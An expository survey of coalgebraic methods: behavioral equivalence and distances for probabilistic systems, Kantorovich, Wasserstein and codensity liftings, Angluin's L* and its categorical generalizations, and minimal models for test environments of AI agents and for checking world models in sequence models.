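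Moss and Viglizzo were interested in game theory, where a player's type specifies the player's beliefs about unknown facts and about the other players' types. They argue that spaces of types are coalgebras and that universal type spaces, which contain every possible type, are final coalgebras.

In *Coalgebraic Trace Semantics for Continuous Probabilistic Transition Systems*, Kerstan and König (2013) compare processes only by the sequences of actions they produce, using a category whose arrows are random. They find that final coalgebras in this category are closely connected to the theorem that extends a measure from simple sets to a whole σ-algebra.

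### Finite approximation by averaging

Many processes have no exact finite quotient. Suppose we change the example so that each state x jumps uniformly with probability x and otherwise halts. The formula ⟨a⟩_{>q} ⊤ then holds at x exactly when x > q, so no two states behave alike.

Chaput, Danos, Panangaden and Plotkin (2014) developed a way to approximate Markov processes by averaging. They treat a process as an operation that sends a function g on states to the function whose value at x is the expected value of g after one step from x. To get a finite model, we can divide the states into finitely many cells and replace the transition probabilities in each cell with their average under a fixed measure on the states.

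With two halves and the uniform measure, the probability of jumping averages 1/4 on the lower half and 3/4 on the upper. The state "low" moves to "low" and "high" with probability 1/8 each, and "high" moves to each with probability 3/8. In the original process, the probability of performing a at least n times from x is x/2ⁿ⁻¹. The finite model replaces x with its average over the cell, so with k cells of equal length the error is at most 1/(2k · 2ⁿ⁻¹). The errors don't build up over time here because every jump is uniform, but in general they can. The averages also depend on the measure we choose.

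An earlier method approximates the process over a limited number of steps. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the finite approximations of Desharnais and colleagues, which have parameters for the number of steps and the accuracy of the probabilities. Any formula true at a state of the process is also true in some approximation, and a countable family of approximations determines the process up to bisimilarity.

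### Continuous time

A process may also change continuously in time, with no smallest step. *Graded Monad Coalgebras for Continuous-Time Transition Systems* replaces the single step function with a function γ_t for every length of time t ≥ 0. Running the process for time 0 must leave the state unchanged, and running it for time r and then t must give the same result as running it for r + t. A homomorphism must commute with every γ_t.

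One of its examples is a machine with two components that each break down independently at rate β and return to service at rate ρ. A four-state model records which components work, and a three-state model records only how many. Merging "only the left works" with "only the right works" is a homomorphism, since from either state the machine loses its working component at rate β and regains the other at rate ρ. If the components broke down at different rates, merging these states would not be a homomorphism.

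Final coalgebras for such systems need a different existence proof, because Lambek's lemma no longer applies and so repeatedly applying the functor doesn't produce them. The paper proves that they exist under conditions that cover finitely supported distributions on Set. The proof doesn't extend to Meas, so it doesn't cover Brownian motion, which is a system of this kind.

The paper also compares its definitions with existing ones for Feller–Dynkin processes, a class of continuous-time processes whose behavior must satisfy certain continuity conditions. States that are bisimilar under the existing definition are behaviorally equivalent under the new one. The converse may fail, because the third system that merges the states need not satisfy the continuity conditions. The two accounts agree on trace equivalence, which compares the probabilities of results observed at finitely many times.

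## Distances between systems that behave almost alike

Behavioral equivalence requires probabilities to match exactly, so a tiny error in an estimate can make two states inequivalent even if they are the same for most practical purposes. Suppose states x and y each make one random move, to "accept" or "reject". State y moves to each with probability 1/2, while x moves to accept with probability 1/2 + ε and to reject with probability 1/2 − ε. The states are inequivalent for every ε above 0, whether it is 0.4 or one in a million.

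A behavioral pseudometric replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number. A pseudometric d on a set X gives each pair of elements a distance, here between 0 and 1. Every element has distance 0 from itself, and the distance is the same in both directions. Distances also satisfy the triangle inequality d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), so a detour through y is never shorter than the direct route. Unlike a metric, a pseudometric allows different elements to have distance 0, which is needed here because different states can behave in exactly the same way.

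### From a functor to a distance

*Coalgebraic Behavioral Metrics* (Baldan, Bonchi and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for defining distances that works for any functor F on sets and any system α: X → F(X).

1. Lift F from sets to pseudometric spaces. This means choosing a rule that turns each pseudometric d on X into a pseudometric dᶠ on F(X). The rule must respect nonexpansive functions, which are functions that never increase a distance.
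2. Pull the lifted distance back along α, so that the new distance between x and y is dᶠ(α(x), α(y)).
3. Take the least pseudometric that step 2 leaves unchanged, which is the least solution of d(x, y) = dᶠ(α(x), α(y)).

A solution always exists, because larger distances between next states never lead to smaller distances between outcomes. We approach the least solution by starting with distance 0 everywhere and applying step 2 repeatedly. If two states p and q can each only return to themselves, they are equivalent, but the equation may reduce to d(p, q) = d(p, q), which every number satisfies. The least solution gives the correct distance, 0.

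For the accept–reject example, which comes from Franck van Breugel and James Worrell, let the type be D(1 + X), where the extra element ✓ means that the process halts. The accept state halts and the reject state returns to itself forever. The lifting uses a discount factor c, with 0 < c ≤ 1. Two next states x′ and y′ count as c · d(x′, y′) apart, and ✓ has distance 1 from every state. The distance between two distributions is the least cost of turning one into the other by moving probability, where moving an amount m over a distance r costs m · r. The iteration then goes as follows:

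- At the start, all distances are 0.
- After one round, accept and reject have distance 1, since one halts and the other doesn't. States x and y still have distance 0, because they move only to states that had distance 0 at the start.
- In the second round, we turn x's distribution into y's by moving probability ε from accept to reject, which are now c apart. This costs c · ε.

Further rounds don't change these values, so d(x, y) = c · ε.

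The same method applies to the three-state chain from the first section, in which a and b output 0 and the third state outputs 1 forever. Suppose that a moves to b or to the third state with probability 1/2 each, while b moves to a with probability 1/2 + δ and to the third state with probability 1/2 − δ. Let states with different outputs have distance 1, and let c = 1. The cheapest way to turn a's distribution into b's moves δ from the third state to a, at distance 1, and 1/2 from b to a, at distance d(a, b). So

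d(a, b) = δ + ½ d(a, b), which gives d(a, b) = 2δ.

If δ is one in a million, a and b are two in a million apart. Merging all states within some tolerance of each other can still merge states that are far apart, because a chain of small distances can connect them.

Homomorphisms never increase these distances. If the lifting preserves isometries (functions that keep all distances the same), then homomorphisms do not change the distances at all, so an exact reduction of a model doesn't either. Equivalent states always have distance 0. To show that states at distance 0 are equivalent, Baldan and colleagues require that the lifting turn metrics into metrics and that repeatedly applying F to a one-element set eventually give the final coalgebra. A distance of this kind can also bound the error in a translated utility function, though de Blanc's procedure compares distributions with a divergence.

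### Test functions and couplings

Baldan and colleagues define two general liftings, both based on an evaluation map ev: F([0, 1]) → [0, 1]. The evaluation map reduces an outcome made of numbers to a single number. For distributions it is the expected value, and for finite sets it can be the maximum. It extends any function f: X → [0, 1] to a function on outcomes,

F̃f = ev ∘ F(f).

For distributions, F̃f gives the expected value of f.

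The Kantorovich lifting uses test functions. The distance between two outcomes s and t is the largest difference that a nonexpansive function can detect:

d↑(s, t) = sup { |F̃f(s) − F̃f(t)| : f: X → [0, 1] nonexpansive }.

The Wasserstein lifting uses couplings. A coupling of s and t is an element w of F(X × X) with F(π₁)(w) = s and F(π₂)(w) = t. Couplings are the witnesses from the definition of bisimulation, except that they may now match states that are some distance apart, at a cost:

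d↓(s, t) = inf { F̃d(w) : w is a coupling of s and t }.

If there is no coupling, the distance is the maximum, 1.

Baldan and colleagues explain the two liftings with three coffee roasters, A, B and C, each next to a café. A and B are 3 apart, A and C are 5 apart, and B and C are 4 apart. The roasters produce 70%, 10% and 20% of the coffee, and the cafés need 20%, 30% and 50%. A coupling is a transport plan, and the cheapest one sends 20% from A to B and 30% from A to C, at a cost of 0.2 · 3 + 0.3 · 5 = 2.1. A test function is the price list of a haulage firm that buys and sells coffee at all three places. It is nonexpansive if the difference between the prices at two places never exceeds the cost of transport between them. With prices of 0 at A, 3 at B and 5 at C, the firm earns 3 · 0.2 + 5 · 0.3 = 2.1. The firm cannot earn more than the cheapest plan costs with any nonexpansive price list,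 so this price list and the plan are both optimal.

The Wasserstein lifting needs more assumptions than the Kantorovich lifting. The evaluation map must satisfy three conditions:

- it is monotone, so larger numbers never give a smaller result;
- for any coupling w of u and v in F([0, 1]), the difference |ev(u) − ev(v)| is at most F̃e(w), where e(r, r′) = |r − r′|;
- it gives 0 exactly to the outcomes that contain no number other than 0.

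The functor must also preserve weak pullbacks, which lets us glue a coupling of s and t to a coupling of t and u and so prove the triangle inequality. Without this condition the inequality can fail, as it does for the functor of triples with at most two distinct entries. Suppose the states 0, 1 and ∗ all have distance 0 from one another, and let ev be the maximum. Then (0, 0, 1) has distance 0 from (∗, ∗, ∗), which has distance 0 from (1, 0, 0). But (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0) have no coupling, so their distance is 1.

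The Kantorovich distance never exceeds the Wasserstein distance if ev satisfies the first two conditions. Let f be nonexpansive and let w be a coupling of s and t. Then

|F̃f(s) − F̃f(t)| = |F̃(f ∘ π₁)(w) − F̃(f ∘ π₂)(w)|
≤ F̃(|f ∘ π₁ − f ∘ π₂|)(w)
≤ F̃d(w).

The first inequality is the second condition, and the last step holds because ev is monotone and |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y). Since f and w were arbitrary, d↑(s, t) ≤ d↓(s, t). If s and t have no coupling, d↓(s, t) is already the maximum. ∎

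The two distances are equal for probability distributions, by the classical Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. They are also equal for finite sets when the evaluation map is the maximum. In that case both give the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from a member of either set to the nearest member of the other.

The Kantorovich and Wasserstein liftings differ for the functor F(X) = X × X, which describes a box with two buttons and no display. Let ev(r₁, r₂) = r₁ + r₂, and allow distances above 1. For any test function f, the outcomes (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₁) both give f(x₁) + f(x₂), so their Kantorovich distance is 0. Their only coupling matches x₁ with x₂ and x₂ with x₁, so their Wasserstein distance is 2d(x₁, x₂). If we add a display to the box, the Kantorovich lifting with this evaluation map can give distance 0 to two states that differ only in which button leads where, although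 a user can easily tell them apart.

### Codensity liftings

Using two evaluation maps, one for each button, repairs the Kantorovich lifting for X × X. The first compares f(x₁) with f(y₁), the second compares f(x₂) with f(y₂), and the lifting takes the larger difference. This gives max(d(x₁, y₁), d(x₂, y₂)), which is also the Wasserstein distance when ev is the maximum.

In *Correspondences between codensity and coupling-based liftings, a practical approach*, Humeau, Petrisan and Rot (2025) construct such families of evaluation maps for functors built from constants, the identity, finite sets, distributions, products and disjoint unions. For deterministic automata, the coupling-based lifting needs only one evaluation map, while the codensity lifting, which uses test functions, needs one for each letter and another for acceptance. Both then give states x and y the distance cⁿ, where c < 1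 and n is the length of the shortest word that the automaton accepts from only one of them.

Codensity liftings generalize test functions further by replacing [0, 1] with any set Ω of possible observation results, together with a structure that specifies how alike two results are. An observation is a map k: X → Ω that respects the structures on X and Ω, and each evaluation map τ: F(Ω) → Ω extends it to a map τ ∘ F(k) on outcomes. The observation that separates two outcomes most determines how alike they are. *Composing Codensity Bisimulations* (2024) describes a version in which Ω can vary between observations.

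We get the Kantorovich lifting if Ω is [0, 1] with its usual distance, and we can get ordinary bisimulation if Ω is {0, 1} with equality. Let R be an equivalence relation on the states of an unlabeled nondeterministic system, and let τ give a set the value 1 if it contains a 1 and 0 otherwise. An observation k respects R if it is constant on each equivalence class. Two sets S and T of next states are related if and only if they have members in exactly the same classes. *Codensity Games for Bisimilarity* (2019) notes that this is the matching condition for bisimulation.

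The categorical setting is a fibration, which assigns to each set X the structures on X, such as all equivalence relations or all pseudometrics. Each function X → Y pulls structures on Y back to structures on X. In the fibrations used here, the structures on each set form a complete lattice, so every family of them has a greatest lower bound, and pulling back preserves these bounds. Lifting F turns a structure on X into one on FX, and pulling that back along α: X → FX gives a structure on X again. We take the greatest fixed point of this operation. For relations, it is the largest bisimulation. For pseudometrics, it is the least distance, because smaller distances count as greater in the lattice.

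*Expressivity of Quantitative Modal Logics* (2021) uses this framework to treat probabilistic bisimilarity and behavioral distances as one notion. It also describes a game in which one player claims that states are alike to some degree and the other tries to refute this by choosing observations. The framework also applies to non-discrete distributions. *Codensity Lifting of Monads and its Dual* (2018) obtains the Kantorovich metric for measures with total mass at most 1 on measurable spaces, which covers the Markov processes of the previous section.

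Every coupling-based lifting is also a codensity lifting, though it may need a very large family of evaluation maps. The converse is false. Humeau and colleagues prove that an established metric on conditional transition systems, where the available moves depend on conditions, comes from a codensity lifting but not from couplings.

In *Case Studies in Generalized Kantorovich-Rubinstein Duality*, Wild, Schröder and colleagues (2025) study when the same evaluation maps give equal distances through couplings and through test functions. They show that this equality fails for the p-Wasserstein distance with p > 1, which takes the p-th root of the expected p-th power of the distance. For our two coins with p = 2, ε = 0.01 and no discount, the best coupling moves probability 0.01 over distance 1, so the coupling distance is √0.01 = 0.1. The best test function gives accept the value 0 and reject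 the value 1, and the resulting difference is only √0.5 − √0.49, or about 0.007.

Wild and colleagues also prove that duality holds for two other distances. The first is the Lévy–Prokhorov distance between distributions, which is popular in machine learning because it is robust to small changes in data. The second is the standard distance between convex sets of distributions, which are common in the theory of Markov decision processes. Test functions have the practical advantage of leading to logics whose formulas can certify that two states are far apart.

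### Choices that affect the distance

Besides the functor, the distance depends on the user's choice of evaluation maps, discount factor and distance on outputs. These choices can change which of two models counts as the better approximation.

Baldan and colleagues list the maximum, the sum and the average as possible evaluation maps for X^A. Suppose we have two approximate models of a device with 100 buttons. In the first model, 99 buttons lead to the right behavior and one leads to a state at distance 1 from the correct one. In the second, every button leads to a state at distance 0.1 from the correct one. With no discount, the maximum gives distances of 1 and 0.1, so the second model is closer. The average gives 0.01 and 0.1, so the first is closer. The maximum seems safer if an agent can choose which button to press, since the agent may press the one that the model gets wrong.

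The discount factor determines how much later differences count. If n steps of probability 1 come before the coin toss in our first example, the distance falls from c · ε to cⁿ⁺¹ · ε. With c = 0.9 and n = 100, this is about 0.00002 · ε, so even a large difference can have little effect on the distance if it comes late.

Without a discount, small differences can build up. Suppose one state returns to itself forever, while another halts with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise returns to itself. Their distance satisfies

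d = 0.001 + 0.999 · c · d.

With c = 1 the solution is 1, the maximum, because the second process is certain to halt eventually and the first never does. With c = 0.9 the solution is about 0.01. The smaller value would badly mislead an agent that cares whether a machine ever fails.

Without a discount, the distance between two states of a deterministic automaton is 0 if they are equivalent and 1 otherwise. With a discount factor below 1, the distance is smaller the longer the states agree. *A Diagrammatic Axiomatisation of Behavioural Distance of Nondeterministic Processes* (Różowski, Piedeleu and colleagues, 2026) applies the recipe to a kind of nondeterministic automaton, using the Hausdorff distance and a factor of 1/2. Two states that are not bisimilar have distance 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the largest number of steps for which they match. The paper also gives a complete set of rules for deriving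 bounds on these distances from diagrams of the automata.

The distance on outputs matters because a coupling for the type O × X exists only if the two outputs are equal. Thermometers that show 20.0 and 20.1 degrees would then be as far apart as possible. To avoid this, Baldan and colleagues treat O as a second space with its own distance and combine that distance with the one between next states, for example by taking the maximum or a weighted sum. In one of their examples, two starting states show the same number. One can move to states that show 0.4 or 0.7, and the other to states that show 0.5 or 1. Each of these four states then repeats forever. The Hausdorff distance is 0.3, because the closest match for the state that shows 1 is the state that shows 0.7. If any difference in outputs counted as 1, the distance would be 1.

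### Thresholds, rewards and different types of system

Some recent work replaces the expected distance under a coupling with a fixed tolerance at each step. Forster, Schröder and colleagues (2026) start from ε-bisimulations in *Computing Distinguishing Formulae for Threshold-Based Behavioural Distances*. For Markov chains, a relation R is an ε-bisimulation if, whenever x R y, for every set A of states, the probability that x moves into A is at most ε more than the probability that y moves to a state related to a member of A. The same must hold with x and y exchanged. The distance between two states is the infimum of all ε for which some ε-bisimulation relates them.

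The threshold distance between the two coins is again ε. But it is only 0.001 between the process that never halts and the one that halts with probability 0.001 at each step, because the tolerance applies afresh at every step. The undiscounted Kantorovich distance between these two processes was 1. The threshold distance therefore measures a model's step-by-step accuracy well, but it is a poor guide to where the process will end up.

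Forster and colleagues prove that the Lévy–Prokhorov lifting gives this same distance. They also provide an algorithm that finds a formula showing that two states are more than ε apart, if they are. The algorithm runs in polynomial time under mild conditions. It doesn't cover Kantorovich distances, which have a separate algorithm.

For systems with rewards, the tolerance can apply to the running total. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues illustrate this with deterministic automata that pay a reward rew(s, a), a natural number, when they read the letter a in state s. A graded simulation is a family of relations A₀, A₁, A₂, …, where the index n is the tolerance that remains. If (s, s′) is in Aₙ, then:

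- if s is accepting, so is s′;
- rew(s, a) ≤ n + rew(s′, a) for every letter a;
- after reading a, the next states are in Aₘ, where m = n − rew(s, a) + rew(s′, a).

The index is a running tolerance that falls when the reward from s is larger than the reward from s′ and rises when it is smaller. For example, take automata with one letter in which every state is accepting. From s the rewards are 3, 0, 3, 0, …, and from s′ they are 0, 3, 0, 3, …. If the index starts at 3, it falls to 0 after the first step, returns to 3 after the second, and continues to alternate. So (s, s′) is in A₃ for a suitable graded simulation, but no smaller index works. In the other direction, (s′, s) can be in A₀, because the total reward from s′ never exceeds the total from s.

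In general, if (s, s′) is in Aₙ, the automaton accepts from s′ every word that it accepts from s, and the total reward from s is never more than n ahead of the total from s′. The union of all the Aₙ is an ordinary simulation that ignores rewards. This comparison allows rewards to arrive at different times and, unlike a discounted distance, doesn't make later ones count for less.

Behavioral distances usually compare systems of the same type. *Expressive Logics For Heterogeneous Quantitative Conformances* (Guthmann, Nora and colleagues, 2026) extends them to systems of different types, using a quantitative version of the relational connectors described earlier. In one example, each state of a system has an ordered list of next states, numbered from 0. A controller selects the next state by outputting a number, then moves at random to a new state of its own. If the number is too large for the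 list, the system gets stuck.

Let v(x, y) be the probability that the system eventually gets stuck when it starts in state y with the controller in state x. This probability is 1 if the controller's number is too large. Otherwise it is the expected value of v at the controller's next state and the selected system state. The probabilities are the least solution of these equations. For example, suppose the system has one state, whose only next state is itself, so 0 is the only valid number. If the controller first outputs 0, then moves with probability 0.9 to a state that outputs 0 forever and with probability 0.1 to a state that outputs 1, v is 0.1 at the start.

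If a function on pairs of states is at least as large as the right-hand side of these equations, it is an upper bound on v, so one can certify a bound without solving for v exactly. Guthmann and colleagues use the same approach to bound the probability that a random process ends with a sequence of labels that a specification accepts, and the expected reward of a controller in a partially observable Markov decision process. When the systems branch finitely and the connector comes from evaluation maps, formulas of a modal logic can certify upper bounds on both quantities.

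## Recovering the smallest model from observations

The comparisons so far assume we know the states and steps of both systems, but often we can only give a machine inputs and watch its outputs. If a finite automaton produces the machine's behavior, that behavior determines a smallest automaton, and an algorithm can find it by asking finitely many questions.

### The minimal automaton as a factorization

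Let L be a language over an alphabet A, and let A* be the set of all finite words. Once a machine has read a word u, only the continuations that lead to acceptance matter for its future behavior. We therefore define a function t that sends each word u to the language

t(u) = {v : uv ∈ L}.

The map t sends two words to the same language if no continuation distinguishes them. For the language E of words over {a, b} with an even number of a's, the image of t contains only E and the language of words with an odd number of a's.

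Taking the derivative of L by each letter of u in turn gives t(u), so the image of t is the set of states of the minimal automaton of L. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, this set is finite exactly when some finite automaton accepts L.

Like every function, t splits into a surjection onto its image M and an inclusion:

A* → M → 𝓛.

Here 𝓛 is the final coalgebra, the set of all languages. A* is also an automaton, whose state is the whole input so far. Let Q be any automaton that accepts L. If we send each word to the state it reaches in Q, and then send that state to the language it accepts, we get t again. So every element of M is the language accepted by some state of Q, and M has at most as many states as Q. In *CALF*, van Heerdt, Sammartino and Silva (2017) call an automaton minimal if the map from A* is surjective, so that every state is reachable, and the map to 𝓛 is injective, so that no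 two states accept the same language.

### Angluin's algorithm

We can't compute the image of t word by word, because there are infinitely many words. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, approximates it with two finite sets of words: S, whose words stand for states, and T, whose words serve as tests. The row of a word u records, for each test v in T, whether uv is in the language L.

The algorithm gets its information from a teacher, which can be a person, a program or the machine itself. It uses a membership query to find out whether a given word is in L, and an equivalence query to find out whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly L. If the automaton doesn't, the teacher supplies a counterexample, which is a word the automaton wrongly accepts or rejects.

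The table contains the rows of all words in S and of their extensions by one letter. L* can build an automaton from it under two conditions:

- The table is closed if the row of every extension is also the row of some word in S. Every transition then has a state to lead to.
- The table is consistent if any two words in S with the same row still have equal rows after we append the same letter to both. Every transition then leads to only one state.

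For the language E, the algorithm starts with S = {ε} and T = {ε}. Three membership queries give the first table.

| Word | In S? | Test ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | 1 |
| a | no | 0 |
| b | no | 1 |

The table isn't closed, because a has row 0 and no word in S does. L* adds a to S and queries its extensions aa and ab.

| Word | In S? | Test ε |
|---|---|---|
| ε | yes | 1 |
| a | yes | 0 |
| b | no | 1 |
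| aa | no | 1 |
| ab | no | 0 |

Now both rows among the extensions also occur in S, so the table is closed. It is consistent because the two words in S have different rows. The hypothesis has one state for each row, and state 1 is initial and accepting. The letter a takes state 1 to the row of a, which is 0, and state 0 to the row of aa, which is 1. The letter b takes state 1 to the row of b, which is 1, and state 0 to the row of ab, which is 0, so it leaves both states unchanged. After five membership queries in total, an equivalence query confirms the hypothesis.

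Consistency never fails in this run, but it does in an example used in *Learning automata and transducers* (Colcombet, Petrişan and Stabile, 2020), where a is the only letter and the language contains only the word a. With the single test ε, the words ε, a and aa have rows 0, 1 and 0, and the first hypothesis accepts every word of odd length. If the teacher returns the counterexample aaa, L* adds it and all its prefixes to S. Now ε and aa have the same row, but appending a gives a and aaa, whose rows are 1 and 0. L* repairs this by adding a to the tests. The rows for the tests ε and a are then (0, 1) for ε, (1, 0) for a, and (0, 0) for both aa and aaa. These three distinct rows give the correct automaton.

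Each repair increases the number of distinct rows, and each counterexample leads to a larger hypothesis. The number of distinct rows never exceeds the number of states in the minimal automaton, so L* must stop if that automaton is finite. The running time is polynomial in the size of the alphabet, the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of the original algorithm.

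### The same algorithm for other types of automata

Computer scientists have adapted L* to many other kinds of automata, usually with a new correctness proof for each. Colcombet and colleagues derive several of these algorithms at once by treating an automaton as a functor. They start with a small category with three objects, *in*, *st* and *out*. One arrow goes from *in* to *st*, one goes from *st* to *out*, and each letter gives an arrow from *st* to itself. A functor from this category to Set that sends *in* to a one-element set and *out* to {0, 1} is a deterministic automaton. The image of *st* is its set of states, and the arrow from *in* to *st* picks out the initial state.

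Replacing Set with another category gives another kind of automaton. In the category of vector spaces, the letters act on the states by linear maps, and the result is a weighted automaton, which assigns a number to each word. For example, the number might be how many a's the word contains. A deterministic automaton that outputs this number needs infinitely many states, one for each count. But the value of uv is the count for u plus the count for v, so as a function of v it is a linear combination of two functions, the count and the constant 1. The minimal weighted automaton therefore has dimension 2. With the tests ε and a, the rows of ε, a and aa are (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). The third row is twice the second minus the first, so aa adds no dimension. For weighted automata, a table is closed if every new row is a linear combination of the rows in S.

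The minimal automaton is again a factorization, this time of the unique arrow from an initial automaton for the language to a final one. The category needs two classes of arrows that act as surjections and injections. Colcombet and colleagues also describe the learning table this way, with two objects in place of the single state object. For deterministic automata, the first object is S, with words identified if they agree on every test in T and on every test formed by adding one letter to the front of a test in T. The second is S together with its extensions, with words identified if they agree on T. The natural map from the first to the second is surjective exactly when the table is closed, and injective exactly when it is consistent. When the map is a bijection, the two objects become the state set of the hypothesis.

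For transducers, which translate words into words, this approach yields a condition that isn't obvious from the original algorithm. Two transducers can produce the same translation but output some letters at different times. To compare states, one first removes the longest prefix shared by all of each state's remaining outputs. The table must then be closed and consistent, and must meet a third condition, that putting a letter in front of the tests doesn't change this shared prefix. Juan Miguel Vilar had already used these three conditions in an algorithm designed for transducers.

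CALF, the framework of van Heerdt and colleagues, treats S as mapping into an unknown minimal automaton, and that automaton as mapping into the possible results of the tests. Membership queries reveal only the composite of the two maps, and factorizing it gives the states of the hypothesis. They prove that consistency is enough to make the hypothesis correct if S already reaches every state, and that closedness is enough if the tests already separate every pair of states. The same theorem can also be used to minimize a known automaton, because searching for reachable states repairs closedness and separating states that behave differently repairs consistency. According to *A Categorical Framework for Learning Generalised Tree Automata* (2020), CALF originally supplied the data structures but no complete algorithm. The 2020 paper provides one that also covers automata that read trees.

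Words aren't sufficient as tests for nondeterministic systems, since two systems can produce the same sequences without being bisimilar. *Coalgebra Learning via Duality* (Barlocco, Kupke and Rot, 2019) uses logical formulas instead. The rows of its table are states of the teacher's system, and the columns are formulas that are true or false at each state. A table is closed if every next state of a listed state satisfies the same listed formulas as some listed state. In one example, the first hypothesis is a single state with an a-loop. The formula ⟨a⟩⟨b⟩⊤ is true at a state if some a-move leads to a state that can perform b. This formula holds in the teacher's system but not in the hypothesis, so it is a counterexample. Adding it and its subformulas to the columns leads to a correct model with four states, although the teacher's system has infinitely many.

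In return, the teacher must also provide the next states of any listed state, whereas in L* the learner gets to a next state by adding a letter to a word. With a nondeterministic black box, the learner can't return to a chosen next state, because the same input may lead elsewhere the next time. The method therefore seems better suited to shrinking a large known model than to discovering an unknown one.

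### Termination and the cost of equivalence queries

The categorical proofs show that the algorithms are correct if they stop, but they stop only under a finiteness condition, which depends on the kind of automaton. For deterministic automata and transducers, the minimal state set must be finite, and for weighted automata the state space must have finite dimension. Barlocco and colleagues require that the states satisfy only finitely many different sets of formulas. For the language of all words aⁿbⁿ, whose minimal automaton is infinite, L* would produce larger and larger hypotheses forever. Some infinite automata still have a finite description, such as nominal automata, which can read letters from an infinite alphabet as long as they only compare the letters for equality. An adaptation of L* learns nominal automata, but the algorithm of Colcombet and colleagues doesn't cover them.

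Changing the category doesn't remove the need for equivalence queries either. A lock that accepts a single secret word of 20 binary digits has a minimal automaton with only 22 states, but there are 1,048,576 possible codes, and each failed membership query about a code rules out only one. Knowing that there are at most 22 states doesn't help much. Given a bound n on the number of states, we can use all words of fewer than n letters as both S and T and get the correct automaton without an equivalence query, but the table grows exponentially with n. Angluin proved that an exponential number of membership queries is unavoidable if we know only the bound.

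In practice, people replace the equivalence query with a finite set of test inputs, which may miss a difference. *An L# Based Algorithm for Active Learning of Minimal Separating Automata* (2026) applies a relative of L* to benchmarks based on control software for ASML's lithography machines, to describe which inputs trigger a bug. The teacher in that work can miss a counterexample, so the learner may accept a model that is too small.

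### Simplified worlds for testing AI agents

Developers may want to test an AI agent in a simulated environment before releasing it. An accurate simulation can take a lot of computation, so *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) studies how to shrink the environment without changing anything the agent could notice. The title refers to the thought experiment in which a computer feeds a brain in a vat the signals it would get from a real world. The paper starts with an interface, which gives the probability of every sequence of outcomes for every sequence of actions. Any model that reproduces the interface is sufficient, however intelligent the agent is.

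The models are probabilistic transducers. For each state and action, a transducer gives a joint probability distribution over the outcome and the next state. If these probabilities don't change over time, the transducer is a coalgebra of type D(Y × X)^A with an initial distribution over states, where Y is the set of outcomes. Every interface has at least one such model, whose state is the complete history of actions and outcomes. Because this model discards nothing, it is usually far larger than necessary.

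One way to reduce a model is to merge bisimilar states. Two states may merge if, for each action, they give the same probability to every combination of an outcome and a class of next states. Rosas and colleagues' definition of a homomorphism respects these combinations, but their definition of bisimulation compares outcomes and next classes separately, and can therefore merge states that behave differently. Suppose two states each output 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. From the first state, the model then repeats the same digit forever, and from the second, it repeats the opposite digit forever. Both states have the same chance of each output and of each next state, but only the first can produce a sequence of only 0s. The separate conditions suffice if the outcome and the next state are independent given the current state and action.

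Bisimulation can leave a model larger than it needs to be, because it merges only states that behave identically. Consider a box with two hidden bits. The agent can read either bit, and reading one resets both to 0. None of the four states 00, 01, 10 and 11 behave alike. But for every sequence of actions and outcomes,

probability from 11 = probability from 01 + probability from 10 − probability from 00.

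If we allow negative weights, we can drop the state 11 and represent it by giving weights 1, 1 and −1 to the other three. With ordinary probabilities we need four states, because each of the four behaviors has a definite result whichever reading comes first, and so none of them is a mixture of different behaviors.

Rosas and colleagues call models with such weights generalized transducers and show that a linear transformation can always reduce them to the smallest possible dimension. This is essentially minimizing a weighted automaton whose letters are pairs of an action and an outcome. However, the hidden states lose their meaning. One can still compute the probability of each outcome, but cannot sample a state with probability −1 and therefore cannot simulate a history of hidden states to inspect.

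A third kind of model merges two histories if they give the same probabilities for all future outcomes under all future actions. Its states are the image of the map from histories to predictions, the probabilistic counterpart of t. Rosas and colleagues call it the ε-transducer and prove that it is the smallest predictive model, where a model is predictive if its states contain no information about future outcomes beyond what the history provides. It therefore describes everything an agent could learn from the interface as events unfold.

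The smallest predictive model can be much larger than other models of the same interface. Suppose the environment secretly picks one of two coins with equal probability and then tosses it forever. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Two hidden states are enough to simulate this, but an observer has to track how many more heads than tails have come up, because each extra head multiplies the odds in favor of the first coin by 9. The ε-transducer therefore has infinitely many states.

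Developers may also want to work backward from a bad outcome to what led to it. A transducer can run in reverse only if the next state and the current action contain all the information about the current state that the whole sequence of actions would provide. For other transducers, developers can still compute how likely each initial state was, given everything that happened afterward, but these beliefs may not be able to generate the interface.

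The best model depends on the purpose. Allowing negative weights saves the most memory, the ε-transducer shows what an agent can learn, and a reversible model helps to trace causes. The theorems cover models that reproduce the interface exactly, and Rosas and colleagues leave approximate models to future work. A reduced environment may omit harms that never affect the agent's inputs, so the outcomes have to include whatever developers want to check.

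### Testing whether a trained model has recovered an automaton

A sequence model, such as a language model, learns to predict the next item in a sequence. If an automaton generated the training sequences, we can test whether the model has recovered it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that checking only the next item can be misleading. In one example, players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks, and a move is legal if its column isn't full. A model that ignores the game so far and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of states.

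Vafa and colleagues instead compare longer continuations, much as L* compares rows. In their tests, a model accepts a continuation if it gives every item in it a probability above 0.01. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test examines the shortest continuations that separate histories leading to different states. Its precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct, and its recall is the share of the true separating continuations that are recovered by the model.

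Their main experiment used directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on three sets of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths found after randomly altering the street lengths, and random walks. The largest models had 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
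|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

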